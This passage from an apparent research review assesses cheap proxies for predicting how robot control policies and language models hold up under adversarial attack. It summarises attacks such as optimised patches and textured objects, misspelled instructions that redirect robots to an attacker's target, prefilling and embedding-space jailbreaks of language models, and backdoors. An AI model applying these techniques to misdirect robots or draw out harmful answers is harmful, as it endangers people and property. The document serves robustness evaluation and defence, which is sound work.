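Once an attack exists, its action shift predicts failure much better than the feature measures do. Wu and colleagues trained one patch against each of FastWAM's 30 layers, measured how far each patch shifted the planned actions, and compared the shifts with success in 200 task runs. The rank correlation was −0.88, so patches that shifted the actions more usually caused more failures.

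They then compared six patches made by different published methods, using ten stored observations per patch to measure the shift and 500 runs to measure success. The rank correlation between shift and success was weaker, at −0.71, and three of the fifteen pairs were in the wrong order. A random ranking of six patches would do at least this well about one time in 15. Some patches had nearly equal success rates (81.0% and 81.2%), so part of the disagreement could be chance.

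These correlations concern attacks on one policy, so they don't establish that action shift can rank policies. In the noise tests by Trinh and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT had a smaller action shift than DeepThinkVLA but was far more fragile under PGD. Action shift is still useful for ranking attacks. An evaluator with thirty candidate patches can measure the action shift each one causes on stored images, then run the task with only the few that cause the largest shifts.

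Action errors on clean images are less informative about task success. Pan and colleagues found that regression and flow-matching policies had the same average action error on held-out demonstrations, even on tasks where their success rates differed. Demonstrations rarely show the robot off course, so the error on them is a poor measure of whether a policy can recover.

Equal action shifts can also lead to different outcomes, depending on how well each policy recovers. Take the earlier example of a gripper pushed 4 mm to the left at every step, and let c be the fraction of the existing offset that remains after the policy's next correction. The offset then follows

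eₜ₊₁ = c · eₜ + 4 mm

The policy reduces the offset when c is below 1, leaves it unchanged when c = 1, and increases it when c is above 1.

| Fraction remaining, c | Offset after 10 steps, attack at every step | Offset after 10 steps, attack at the first step only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 1.0 | 40 mm | 4 mm |
| 1.1 | 64 mm | 9 mm |

All three policies have the same one-step action shift. If the task tolerates a 20 mm offset, only the first policy still succeeds when the attack continues. In a real task, c also varies with the situation, and a policy that has knocked over a can cannot undo the error by correcting its later actions.

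The procedure in *Much Ado About Noising* nearly measures c, because it pushes the robot slightly off course and records the policy's next action. But the Lipschitz estimate keeps only the size of the response. If the gripper is 4 mm too far left, the estimate is the same whether the policy moves it 4 mm back or another 4 mm left. Recording whether the response points back towards the original path would make the procedure a test of recovery. The test still wouldn't use adversarial images, so it would have to be combined with a measurement of how far an attack can shift each action.

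Wu and colleagues examined recovery directly by showing FastWAM the patch for only one planning round. As soon as the patch was gone, the policy's actions almost matched those it would choose in the same state without a patch. They still differed from the actions at the same point in time in a separate, unattacked run, because the robot was now somewhere else. The difference from the unattacked run was larger when the patch was present in every round.

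A test on stored images can measure only the first difference. The second includes changes that may not cause the task to fail, such as making the same movements slightly later or taking another good route to the can. Neither measurement can replace a count of failed runs.

An earlier method, Greedy Worst-Case Reward, tries to estimate the outcome of a whole attacked episode from a single run. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed it mainly for agents that play simple games. At each step, the tester calculates upper and lower bounds on the agent's score for every available action, over all images within the perturbation budget. The tester uses these bounds to find the actions an attacker might be able to cause, carries out the one the agent rates lowest, and continues from the resulting state.

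Following every possible choice would give a true worst case, but the number of branches can grow exponentially, as it does in CROP-LoRe. The greedy version follows only one branch, so its computing time grows linearly with episode length, but it may miss an attack that starts with a harmless-looking action and does its damage later. Loose bounds can cause the opposite error by including actions that no real perturbation could produce, which makes the agent look too fragile. The result is therefore an estimate, not a guaranteed limit in either direction.

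The method also assumes that the agent chooses from a short list of actions and has a reasonable estimate of how good each one is. A robot policy trained by behaviour cloning instead outputs continuous movements or long sequences of tokens, and it learns which action a demonstrator would take, not how much worse the alternatives are. To apply the same idea to the can policy, a developer would have to train a separate network to predict success from each state and action, and any errors in its predictions would carry over to the proxy.

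## Predictors that were checked against measured outcomes

Several robotics groups have compared forecasts of task success with actual runs under natural changes, such as new lighting or a lower table, but not under optimised attacks. Two groups outside robotics have checked low-compute predictors against the results of attacks, one on language models and the other on image classifiers.

### RoboART and changed surroundings

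Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, introduced RoboART, a method for predicting how often a robot will succeed in changed surroundings without running it there. The tester needs the policy's success rate under ordinary conditions and a set of camera images from the start of ordinary runs. The method has four steps:

1. An image-editing model alters ordinary images to show the new condition, such as blue light or a trash can on the table. It makes four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all.
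2. The tester passes the edited images through the policy and records its internal features.
3. For each edited image, the tester calculates the average distance between its features and those of the k most similar ordinary images.
4. An image counts as an anomaly if this distance exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate is the share of images that are not anomalies.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set a value that a known share of new examples will exceed. Suppose the can policy succeeds in 65% of ordinary runs. The tester sorts the distances of 100 held-out ordinary images and takes the 66th smallest as the threshold, so about 35% of ordinary images exceed it, matching the 35% failure rate. If 80 of 100 images exceed the threshold after being edited to show blue light, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%.

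Conformal prediction limits only how many new ordinary images will exceed the threshold. It does not guarantee that unfamiliar images lead to failures, a hypothesis that Majumdar and colleagues tested in more than 500 grasping trials on a physical arm.

The two policies tested were a standard diffusion policy and a hybrid that leaves part of the movement to a motion planner. Each succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials. The twelve new conditions were three colours of light, three table colours, four objects that partly hid others, a person standing close by, and a different table height. Each policy ran at least 20 times in each condition. A second set of predictions used unedited camera images from those trials, about 20 per condition instead of 100.

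| | Hybrid policy | Standard diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, edited images | 10 points | 19 points |
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error, real images | 20 points | 21 points |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A random ranking of twelve conditions would reach 0.7 less than 1% of the time. RoboART also made some correct predictions that were hard to guess, such as that changing the table height by a few centimetres would reduce success more than having a person near the table. The height change cut success from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference.

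Majumdar and colleagues describe the errors as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. Chance alone would produce an average error of about 9 points, so that description seems right for the hybrid policy but generous for the standard one. They also used different settings for the two policies (5 neighbours among 3,000 reference images for the hybrid, 10 among 500 for the standard) and found that the predictions for the standard policy depended on this choice. Someone testing a new policy would have to choose the settings without hardware results.

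None of the twelve conditions was adversarial, and the method may not work for attacks. In the detection tests on π0 by Wang, Xu and Li, feature distance separated images with the EDPA patch from clean ones almost perfectly. A threshold set as in RoboART would therefore flag nearly all the patched images and predict a success rate near zero, but π0 still succeeded in 82% of those runs. RoboART also uses only the first image of each run, so it would miss an attack that starts later.

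### Action shift under 22 visual conditions

Action shift has done even better at ranking natural changes, although only in simulation. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (*It's Not Just More Demos*, 2026) trained one ACT policy to pass a cube between two arms and another to stack cubes. They rendered the same scenes with four kinds of change that don't affect the correct action: new surface colours, different lighting, irrelevant objects near the target, or a cloth under the cubes. Each kind had four strengths, and six combinations brought the total to 22 conditions.

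Their measure, action drift, is the action shift computed after rescaling each number in the action by its statistics in the demonstrations, so that differences in units don't distort it. Computing it over tens of thousands of image pairs took about 15 minutes on an A2000, a workstation GPU. They then ran each task 100 times in each condition. Average success fell from 96% to 30% for passing the cube and from 90% to 32% for stacking. The rank correlation between drift and failure rate was 0.88 for passing and 0.95 for stacking.

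In the stacking task, success averaged 0% over the four distractor conditions and 3% over the six combinations. If these ten conditions were the most damaging, a proxy that separated them from the other twelve but ordered each group at random would already reach a correlation of about 0.75. Drift reached 0.95, so it did more than separate the two groups.

D'urso and colleagues also used drift to choose extra training examples. For passing the cube, training on the 20 examples with the highest drift raised average success to 74%, compared with 56% for 20 random examples. For stacking, 30 high-drift examples gave 63% and 30 random ones gave 60%. Examples chosen to cover different kinds of action error worked better in both tasks (96% for passing and 76% for stacking), which suggests that the highest-drift examples often expose the same weakness.

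The study used only one policy per task, so it ranks changes to a single policy's input, as the comparison of patches on FastWAM does. It can't show whether drift ranks policies. D'urso and colleagues warn against using drift as a general predictor of success, since a small shift can build up over a run and a large one may be a valid alternative action. They also chose the conditions by hand, whereas an attacker would search for exceptions, such as a small shift just before the grasp that causes failure.

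### Predicting runs with generated video

Comparisons across several policies come mostly from world models that generate video of a robot carrying out given actions. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a model that received only the first image and the policy's action sequence for each of 90 sessions with six policies. GPT-5 then judged from the generated videos whether the task had succeeded. The predicted and real success rates had a linear correlation of 0.983.

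*DreamTrue* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.937 between predicted and measured outcomes, with an average error of 7 percentage points, over 24 combinations of policy, simulated task and difficulty. A baseline model had an error of 13 points, partly because its videos showed grasps succeeding when they had actually failed. This kind of mistake would be especially harmful in a robustness test, where many runs fail.

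Both models predict the effects of actions the policy has already chosen, so they don't test how the policy reacts to a changed image. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) comes closer to a robustness test by comparing predicted and real success with new backgrounds, distracting objects and unfamiliar target objects. The predictions tracked real success closely for backgrounds and distractors. Every policy did badly with unfamiliar target objects, so there was little difference to rank them by. The researchers also searched for unsafe behaviour in the simulator and reproduced examples on real robots.

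None of these three comparisons involved optimised attacks. A tester could add an adversarial perturbation to the frames the video model generates. This would save robot time, but optimising the perturbation would take just as much work.

### Forecasts fixed in advance for noisy object positions

*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) studied policies that receive an object's position as numbers instead of images. Developers often add noise to these positions during training so that the policy learns not to rely on them too much. Malili wanted to predict how far a policy would discount the noisy reading, and recorded each test's predictions and pass marks before collecting its data.

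Suppose the can policy receives the can's position with a typical error of s = 12 mm. It also has a hint. In the demonstrations, people steer towards the can, so the gripper's own position suggests where the can is. Let V be the variance of the error in that hint. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which gives the reading a weight of

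α = (1/s²) / (1/s² + 1/V) = V/(V + s²)

Malili's diffusion policies for the can task behaved as if the hint had a typical error of 6.9 mm, so V ≈ 48 and α ≈ 48/(48 + 144) = 0.25. If the reading shifts by 10 mm, the policy's estimate of the can's position shifts by only 2.5 mm.

V has to be estimated from a trained policy, because standard models of the demonstrations overestimate it several times. Malili trained policies with 12 mm of noise, shifted the reading by 5 mm in each direction at stored states, and compared their responses with those of policies trained without noise. This comparison gave α, which the formula converted to V. With V fixed, the same formula predicted α for policies trained at other noise levels. The average error was 0.025 over ten predictions, covering two tasks and two network types. The classical method, which estimates V from the demonstrations, had an average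 error of 0.37.

In another registered test, Malili used α to predict the success rates of new diffusion policies on the can task. The predictions came from a curve fitted to policies trained with 0, 6, 12 and 24 mm of noise. Each actual success rate was measured over 120 runs.

| Training noise | α, predicted | α, measured | Success predicted from measured α | Success predicted from training noise alone | Success, measured |
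|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mm | 0.359 | 0.354 | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| 18 mm | 0.133 | 0.137 | 40.2% | 39.7% | 37.5% |

The predictions from α are within 3 points of the measured success rates, but as Malili points out, the amount of training noise predicts success equally well. The test was also fairly easy, because the new noise levels lie exactly halfway between levels that Malili had already tested, where success was 88%, 65% and 22%. Averaging the neighbouring results gives predictions of 76.5% and 43.5%.

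These success rates come from runs with perfect readings, so they don't measure robustness to noise or attack. They still matter for any proxy based on stored inputs. A policy with a low α looks robust at stored states because errors in the reading hardly change its actions, but success at the task fell as α fell.

The apparent protection also shrank once the policy controlled the robot. The gripper's position then reflects where the policy has been steering, including any earlier mistakes. When Malili added a constant 10 mm offset to the readings, all 15 policies that passed the preliminary checks responded more strongly than expected from α, and eight followed the offset almost completely. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by making the can appear steadily out of place, although Malili tested only simple offsets and Gaussian noise in simulation.

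### Language models under optimised attack

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, compared their proxies with adversarial results. They sent 300 harmful requests to 33 openly available language models, ranging from models with extra safety training to models tuned mainly for capability. The full evaluation combined six attacks that together rewrote each request in 727 ways. An attack counted as successful if any rewritten request produced an answer that two automated judges both classified as harmful.

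They tested three proxies:

- direct prompting, which sends the request unchanged;
- prefilling, which inserts the beginning of a compliant answer and lets the model continue;
- an embedding-space attack, which uses gradients to adjust the vectors that represent the words, without requiring the result to correspond to any real text.

The full evaluation took 1,731 seconds per request on an H100 GPU, while direct prompting and prefilling each took about 1 second and the embedding-space attack took about 5. For 300 requests, the full evaluation would take 144 GPU-hours per model, compared with about 5 minutes for direct prompting or prefilling and 25 minutes for the embedding-space attack. The claimed speedup of three orders of magnitude holds for direct prompting and prefilling, but the embedding-space attack is about 350 times faster than the full evaluation.

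Beyer and colleagues give a linear correlation of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.94 as their main results, but the two figures describe different proxies. The 0.94 is for direct prompting across model families, where its linear fit was poor, so the 0.87 presumably belongs to the embedding-space attack. The abstract of their workshop version has 0.86 and 0.97, with no explanation for the difference. The 0.94 is safer to use than the 0.97 because the full text links it to a specific comparison, though direct prompting ranked these models very well by either figure.

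This is surprising because direct prompting produced harmful answers less than 5% of the time, except on models that failed under almost every attack. But the small differences between models were informative once there were enough requests to measure them. With fewer than 50 requests, many models had no failures, and the embedding-space attack ranked the models better than direct prompting did. As models become more robust, testers will need more requests to see any difference.

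The outcome was measured under adversarial attack, but the attacks used their recommended settings and were not tuned to each model. Many of the 33 models are also variants of the same few base models. The same judges scored both the proxies and the attacks, so if they consistently scored a model's answers wrongly, it could look better or worse on both, which would inflate the correlation. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues argue in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) that automated judges are unreliable on attacked models, partly because attacks distort the style of the answers. Robot tasks can avoid this problem because a simulator can check the outcome directly, such as whether the can is in the bin.

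Direct prompting's success as a predictor doesn't support using noise tests on robots. An unchanged harmful request tests the model's tendency to comply, which is what the attacks exploit. The equivalent for a robot is its ordinary success rate, which was a very poor predictor of adversarial robustness for Kalra and colleagues' diffusion policy on the can task.

### Scoring image networks before training

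*Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict the robustness of image classifiers before they are trained, so that researchers can choose among many architectures without adversarially training each one.

The score is the product of two quantities computed from the network's random initial weights. The first measures how similarly different images would change those weights during training. The second measures how sharply the loss curves around an image. To measure this curvature, the tester computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, moves the image a step in the direction of the gradient's sign, computes the gradient again, and divides the change in the gradient by the size of the step. A higher score predicts lower robustness.

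To test the score, Feng and colleagues adversarially trained 223 networks, attacked them, and compared the score's ranking of the networks with their ranking by measured robustness. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.33. The score therefore ordered about two in three pairs correctly, compared with one in two for guessing.

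Even this modest accuracy can help when there are many candidates. Scoring 1,000 architectures took 0.017 GPU-days, or about 24 minutes. After adversarial training, the highest-scoring architecture was 50.0% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, compared with 48.6% for the best competing network.

The results also depended on the attack. On a separate collection of 6,466 architectures without adversarial training, τ was 0.38 when attacks could change pixels by at most 0.1/255. When larger changes were allowed, τ rose to 0.47 for the one-step gradient attack but fell to around zero for an improved version of PGD and for Square Attack. Feng and colleagues plausibly suggest that the stronger attacks reduced almost every network's accuracy to near zero, leaving nothing to rank, a problem that also affected the white-box results of Kalra and colleagues. This also means that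 agreement with a one-step attack is no evidence of agreement with a stronger one.

A score based on initial weights is of little use shortly before deployment. By then the developer usually has several trained versions of one architecture, and the differences between them come from training, which the score does not reflect.

### Why a short attack may predict better than noise

A short attack, with perhaps one to five gradient steps on stored images, uses the trained weights. In the linear model of a policy, a single step along the sign of the gradient produces the worst-case shift, ε‖w‖₁, so it would correctly rank the two invented policies that could not be distinguished using random noise. On a real policy, a few more steps let the attack follow the curve of the network's response, which random noise can do only by chance.

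A short attack also stays within the attacker's budget, so any failure it causes in a task run is a real adversarial failure. Like the noise test, it gives an upper limit on the policy's success rate under the best attack, but its limit will usually be lower and so closer to the true rate.

Using stored images can greatly reduce the number of gradient computations. For example, a full evaluation of 600 runs, each with 100 planning steps and ten PGD steps per planning step, would require 600,000 gradient computations, while three steps on each of 200 stored images would require 600. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Petrov and colleagues propose reducing computation further by using linear regression to estimate the gradient from the network's internal features, which removes the backward pass. But for most robot developers, getting gradients to flow through the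 whole policy is probably a bigger obstacle than computing a few hundred of them.

Like PGD, a short attack that maximises the action shift has to start from a random point within the budget, unless the tester chooses a direction to push the action. Short attacks share some weaknesses with full ones, including gradient masking and badly chosen objectives, and they can also stop too early. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, two of the three policies swapped ranks between one step and ten, and Jiang's attack was still getting stronger after 50 steps. If some policies need many more steps than others before they fail, a short attack will rank them too high. The case for short attacks over noise is therefore mainly theoretical, with some support from the embedding-space results on language models, and it still needs a proper test on robot policies.

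### The test a robot proxy would have to pass

A convincing test needs many policies. The table gives the approximate 95% interval around a measured rank correlation of 0.8.

| Policies tested | Plausible range of the true correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.3 to 0.99 |
| 14 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| 30 | 0.6 to 0.9 |

A low false-negative rate is even harder to establish. If a proxy flags all 14 of 14 fragile policies, its true false-negative rate could still be almost 20%. Showing that the rate is below 10% takes 29 fragile policies with no misses. The policies should also differ in their encoders, action heads and training, because 30 saved versions of one policy are much less informative than 30 separate policies.

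The researchers would have to tune the attacks to each policy and use several perturbation budgets, so that the success rates are neither all high nor all zero. They should test the proxy on tasks, and preferably whole policy families, that were not used to design it. They should also record the predictions and the cut-off before running the attacks. Otherwise they could try several layers, distance measures or noise levels and report only the one that happened to fit.

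Malili's result is a good reason to compare new proxies with simple baselines, namely clean success, a noise test, a short attack and basic facts about each policy's training. The comparison should test how well each one predicts the same outcomes. There is no reason to prefer a new proxy that can't beat the baselines.

No published study seems to meet this standard for robot policies. No one has made even a basic comparison across policies for the five-minute encoder check. Zhang and colleagues used held-out policies to test whether a defence learned on some tasks would protect a policy trained for another, but they did not forecast robustness.

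A large laboratory could run a study on this scale, however. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) compared fourteen pretrained policies on the same 8,000 pairs of simulated cases, with and without a sudden change in the scene. Every policy did worse after the change, with π0.5 falling from 79.7% to 65.7%. These changes were not attacks. Adding attacks for thirty policies would take 4,500 GPU-hours before tuning, based on the earlier estimate of 150 GPU-hours per policy for three budgets. The language-model study by Beyer and colleagues used about 4,800.

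## What the cheap checks miss and how to combine them with full tests

Even a proxy that passed such a test would be validated only for the attacks in the study. Besides pixel changes and patches, Li and colleagues list attacks that place misleading text in the workspace, send false signals into the robot's sensors or add a slow drift to its action chunks. They also cover backdoors, which an attacker plants in the training data and which stay inactive until a chosen trigger appears. A tester who adds noise to ordinary images is very unlikely to reproduce that trigger.

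### Which attacks each proxy covers

In the table, "observes" means the tester applies an optimised change of this type. "May infer" means the tester applies a different change whose effect on the policy could be related. "Blind" means the tester never varies the input the attack exploits, or never runs the part of the task it exploits.

| Proxy | Small pixel changes | Patches | 3D objects | Altered instructions | Attacks spread over time |
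|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action shift under noise, stored images | May infer | May infer | May infer | Blind | Blind |
| Complete task runs under noise | May infer | May infer | May infer | Blind | May infer |
| Encoder check with random perturbations | May infer | May infer | May infer | Blind | Blind |
| Feature distance on edited images (RoboART) | May infer | May infer | May infer | Blind | Blind |
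| Short pixel attack, stored images | Observes | May infer | May infer | Blind | Blind |
| Short patch attack, stored images | May infer | Observes | May infer | Blind | Blind |

Most of the "may infer" entries have little evidence behind them. A certificate from randomized smoothing doesn't fit the scheme, because it covers every pixel change within its total budget, whatever the shape or timing, but patches and 3D objects normally exceed that budget.

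Tests on images also miss problems elsewhere in the robot. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary disturbances, VLA models kept on average only 48% of their clean success rate when their actions were delayed. The success rate can itself miss the harm an attack does, because a robot may collide with something and still finish the task. In addition to success, *SABER* (2026) measures how much longer a robot's action sequence becomes under attack and how many more constraints it violates.

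### One misspelled word

Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed only the written instruction. In one example, the instruction "put the bowl on the staove" led the robot to put the bowl on a plate. The edits had to be small, leave the original command readable and avoid naming the attacker's target. An attack counted as successful only if the robot reached that target and failed the original task.

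They tested nine VLA models on LIBERO, using only episodes in which the model could do both tasks when given unaltered instructions. The attack succeeded in 82.8% to 97.5% of these episodes, changing 3.4 characters on average. The highest rate was for π0.5, whose performance barely dropped under Pang and colleagues' transferred patches. No test that keeps the instruction fixed could have revealed this weakness. A developer could add random misspellings to a noise test, but, like random pixel noise, they would mostly miss the damaging changes.

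The attack also shows why scores on stored images can mislead. To find a good misspelling, Puthumanaillam and colleagues first compared the policy's actions under each candidate with its actions under a plain request for the attacker's task. They then ran the best candidates in the simulator, added the new camera images to the comparison and searched again. They needed these runs because each altered action takes the robot somewhere that the original images don't show.

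Their analysis makes this precise. Let εₖ be the difference, at step k of the attacked run, between the robot's action and one that leads to the attacker's target. After K steps, the robot's distance from a run that reaches the target is at most

L · (αᴷ⁻¹ε₀ + αᴷ⁻²ε₁ + … + εₖ₋₁), with k = K in the last term

L is how strongly the robot's state responds to an action, and α is the factor by which an existing deviation can grow in one step. If α is 1.1 and the run has ten steps, the first difference counts about 2.4 times as much as the last. The formula uses differences measured at the states the attacked robot visits. Images stored from clean runs show few of those states, whether the attack uses pixel changes or misspellings.

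Developers may do better to defend against this attack than to predict it. With π0.5 on one LIBERO suite, a spelling corrector lowered the attack's success rate from 95.1% to 31.8%. Mapping each instruction to the nearest command on an approved list lowered it to 7.4% and kept 94.2% of the policy's success on clean instructions. An attacker who knew the list might still find a misspelling that is closer to a different approved command.

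### Objects seen from changing angles

A camera on the robot's wrist sees a patch from constantly changing angles. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared a flat patch with a 3D object, a mustard bottle whose whole surface carried an optimised texture, in a simulated task where the policy had to reach a soup can. Seen almost face-on, the patch made the policy fail in 77% of runs and the bottle in 79%. At viewing angles of 70 to 90 degrees, the failure rates were 44% with the patch and 57% with the bottle. A patch test would therefore have estimated the bottle's effect fairly well from a nearly face-on view, but underestimated it from the side.

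The attack's objective mattered much more than its shape. The policy failed in only 15% of runs when Lee and colleagues optimised the texture mainly to maximise the action shift, but in 82% when they optimised it to pull the gripper towards the bottle. The first texture briefly disturbed the robot, which recovered once the bottle left the camera's view. The second kept the bottle in view and caused an average action error about eleven times as large, although its objective didn't include the action shift.

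Their results for the second texture at different starting distances are a further warning against judging damage by action shift:

| Distance from gripper to bottle at the start | Average error in movement | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 25–36 cm | 0.53 | 65.6% |
| 36–47 cm | 0.51 | 77.0% |
| 47–58 cm | 0.45 | 83.4% |
| 58–69 cm | 0.40 | 85.2% |
| 69–80 cm | 0.35 | 97.6% |

The two columns rank the conditions in exactly opposite orders. A longer approach presumably gives the attack more steps to divert the gripper, so smaller errors add up to more failures. Each row comes from 500 runs, so chance can't explain the overall pattern.

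The attack also worked outside simulation. Lee and colleagues tested it on a Fetch robot using printed textures, with 30 trials for each of four combinations of scene and object. The robot failed in 60% to 77% of the trials.

### Several objectives and several moments

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared attack objectives on the same four versions of Dreamer, an agent that learns to act partly by practising inside its learned model of the world. The comparison covered 20 simulated tasks, or 80 combinations of agent and task. The table shows how often each objective did the most damage.

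| What the attack maximises | Strongest in |
|---|---|
| Drop in the agent's estimate of its future reward | 32 of 80 |
| Randomness of the agent's action | 28 of 80 |
| Change in the agent's distribution over actions | 12 of 80 |
| Change in the agent's internal state | 4 of 80 |
| Mismatch between the observed state and the one the agent predicted | 4 of 80 |

The third objective is the closest to action shift, the natural choice for a short attack on stored images, but it was the strongest in only 15% of cases. That figure is probably too low because, according to the published procedure, every attack starts from the unaltered image instead of a random point within the budget. This weakens the objectives based on action change and internal state, especially in the single-step attacks, which make up half of each score. Relying on one objective would still be unwise.

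Performance under random noise ranked the four agents fairly well in these tests. On the ten DeepMind Control Suite tasks, the order was the same as under the mismatch attack, and on ten robot manipulation tasks only two agents switched places. But the mismatch attack was rarely the strongest. On the manipulation tasks, Dreamer-InfoNCE did better than R2-Dreamer under noise but worse under the other four attacks. The overall averages in *ARB4WM* don't show how well noise predicts the attacks, because they include the noise result as one of their six parts.

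The timing of an attack also changes its effect. The attack here lowers the agent's estimate of its future reward. The scores below are for R2-Dreamer on four tasks, averaged over a range of budgets. The maximum score is 1.

| Frames changed | Score under attack | Score under random noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| First half of the run | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Second half of the run | 0.74 | 0.94 |
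| Every second frame | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.94 | 0.96 |

A test on single stored images would give the same result for all six rows. These agents carry memory from one frame to the next, which may be why early changes do more harm than late ones and why frequent clean frames help them recover. A policy without memory could behave differently. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) notes that most evaluations leave the perturbation in place for the whole run, and examines whether its effects last after it is removed. Li and colleagues warn that single-step measurements may greatly underestimate the risk from attacks with lasting effects.

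### When nearly every policy is fragile

The value of passing a proxy test depends on what share of policies are fragile. Suppose a proxy flags 80% of fragile policies (a sensitivity of 0.8) and clears 70% of sound ones (a specificity of 0.7). The table shows the results for 1,000 policies.

| | 300 are fragile | 950 are fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile policies cleared | 60 | 190 |
| Sound policies cleared | 490 | 35 |
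| Fragile share of all cleared policies | 11% | 84% |

The proxy is equally accurate in both columns, but the second column has so few sound policies that the fragile policies the proxy misses outnumber them, even though it misses only a modest share.

Published policies seem closer to the second column, at least when the attacker has the weights and can edit the image. PGD stopped all the surgical policies, and tuned patches stopped π0, π0.5 and FastWAM almost completely. In Kalra and colleagues' tests, 92% of the competent policy-task pairs were fragile, as were 91% of those that passed the noise test.

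Other attacks do less damage. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a textured sphere 3 cm across lowered average success by 31% to 40% for two VLA models, π0 and RDT. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), reduced versions of a patch attack succeeded 39% to 84% of the time against published versions of the Hume model. The pass mark determines whether such policies count as fragile. Published results may also exaggerate how common fragility is, because researchers are more likely to report attacks that work. A developer should therefore estimate the share of fragile policies separately for each threat, using full tests of similar policies.

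If 95% of policies are fragile, a proxy with a specificity of 70% would need a sensitivity of about 99.6% for only 10% of the policies it clears to be fragile. Demonstrating that sensitivity with 95% confidence would require testing the proxy on about 730 fragile policies without it missing any. No realistic study of robot policies could do this, so a proxy can't replace the full test as the final check before deployment.

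### Choosing what to test first

A proxy can still help decide the order of full tests. In the second column of the table, a team would find a sound policy about once in 20 full tests if it picked policies at random, and about once in six if it tested only those the proxy had cleared. Because the team deploys a policy only after it passes the full test, a mistake by the proxy wastes time but doesn't put a fragile policy into use.

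The saving disappears if the proxy is unrelated to robustness, and a proxy that ranks the policies in reverse makes the search longer. Noise as a proxy might have done this on the can task in Kalra and colleagues' study. The team also has to keep testing when the first few policies fail, since the best one may have a poor proxy score.

Short attacks can mislead in the same way. Trinh and colleagues tested OpenVLA with 60 runs per task and condition. A single-step attack lowered success by 5 percentage points on closing a drawer and raised it by 6.7 points on moving one object near another. Both changes are small enough to be chance. Ten-step PGD lowered success by 20 points on each task. An evaluator who ran the longer attack only if the short one worked would have missed both weaknesses.

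### Needing fewer full tests

A proxy can also make an estimate of average performance more precise. Suppose a team wants to know how often the can policy succeeds under attack across 2,000 starting scenes. It measures the action shift in all 2,000, then runs the full attack in 200 scenes chosen at random. Success averages 40% in the 200 scenes and falls by about 3 points for each 0.01 increase in action shift. The shift averages 0.060 in the sample but 0.066 over all the scenes. The sampled scenes were slightly easier than average, so the team lowers its estimate by 1.8 points, to 38.2%.

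In general, the regression estimate is

estimate = ȳ + b(X̄ − x̄)

Here ȳ and x̄ are the average result and average proxy score in the sample, X̄ is the average proxy score over all scenes, and b is the slope of the line fitted to the sample. With a reasonably large sample, this adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 − ρ², where ρ is the linear correlation between proxy and result.

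The number of tests needed for a given precision falls by the same factor. With a correlation of 0.86, close to what Beyer and colleagues found for language models, the factor is 1 − 0.86² ≈ 0.26, so about a quarter as many full tests are enough. With a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 0.84, so the team needs only 16% fewer tests. Nobody has established the correlation for attacks on robot policies, but the team can estimate it from its own 200 tests.

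A high correlation between a proxy and the outcomes of attacked runs will be hard to reach if each scene has only one such run. Suppose the scenes' true success rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each run either succeeds or fails, so the outcomes have a standard deviation of 50 points. Even a proxy that matched every scene's true success rate exactly would have a correlation of only 20/50 = 0.4 with the outcomes. The rest of the variation comes from chance within each run, which no proxy can predict.

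The method depends on several assumptions:

- The team chooses the fully tested scenes at random. If it picks those with the worst proxy scores, it has to know each scene's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.
- The proxy is measured the same way in every scene, and the average describes those scenes. If the 2,000 scenes are themselves a sample from a wider range, the fourfold saving falls to about threefold.
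- The sample is large enough to estimate the slope. With a correlation of 0.4 and only eight full tests, the uncertainty in the slope cancels out the saving.
- The full attack is well tuned. Otherwise the team gets a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

The relationship doesn't have to be linear, and a useless proxy does little harm in a large sample because the fitted slope will be close to zero. This makes the regression estimate much safer than using the proxy alone. But the estimate is only an average, so it doesn't show which scenes are dangerous, and it can't certify an individual policy when the average is over many policies.

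The team can order its tests by proxy score and still estimate an average, but it should set aside a random sample for the estimate before choosing the most suspicious cases.

### Training for the proxy

A proxy can stop correlating with robustness once developers start to improve its score. Ahmed's radius training and Jiang's retrained encoder each improved the proxy score without making the policy robust.

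Selection causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose a team picks the best of 20 policies by a proxy whose correlation with robustness is 0.4. On average, the winner's proxy score will be almost 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, but its robustness will be only about 0.75 above. The team should expect the winner to do less well on the full test than its proxy score suggests, even though the proxy's correlation with robustness hasn't changed.

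A proxy that doesn't adapt to the defence is particularly likely to overrate image filters. JPEG compression raised Tai's encoder ceiling more than the other filters did. In the *ARB4WM* tests, JPEG and median filtering restored the most performance against attacks that ignored the filter, but they lost more of this benefit than added noise did when the attacker optimised through the filter. A developer who chose a defence by its encoder score could easily have picked one that an informed attacker can largely get around.

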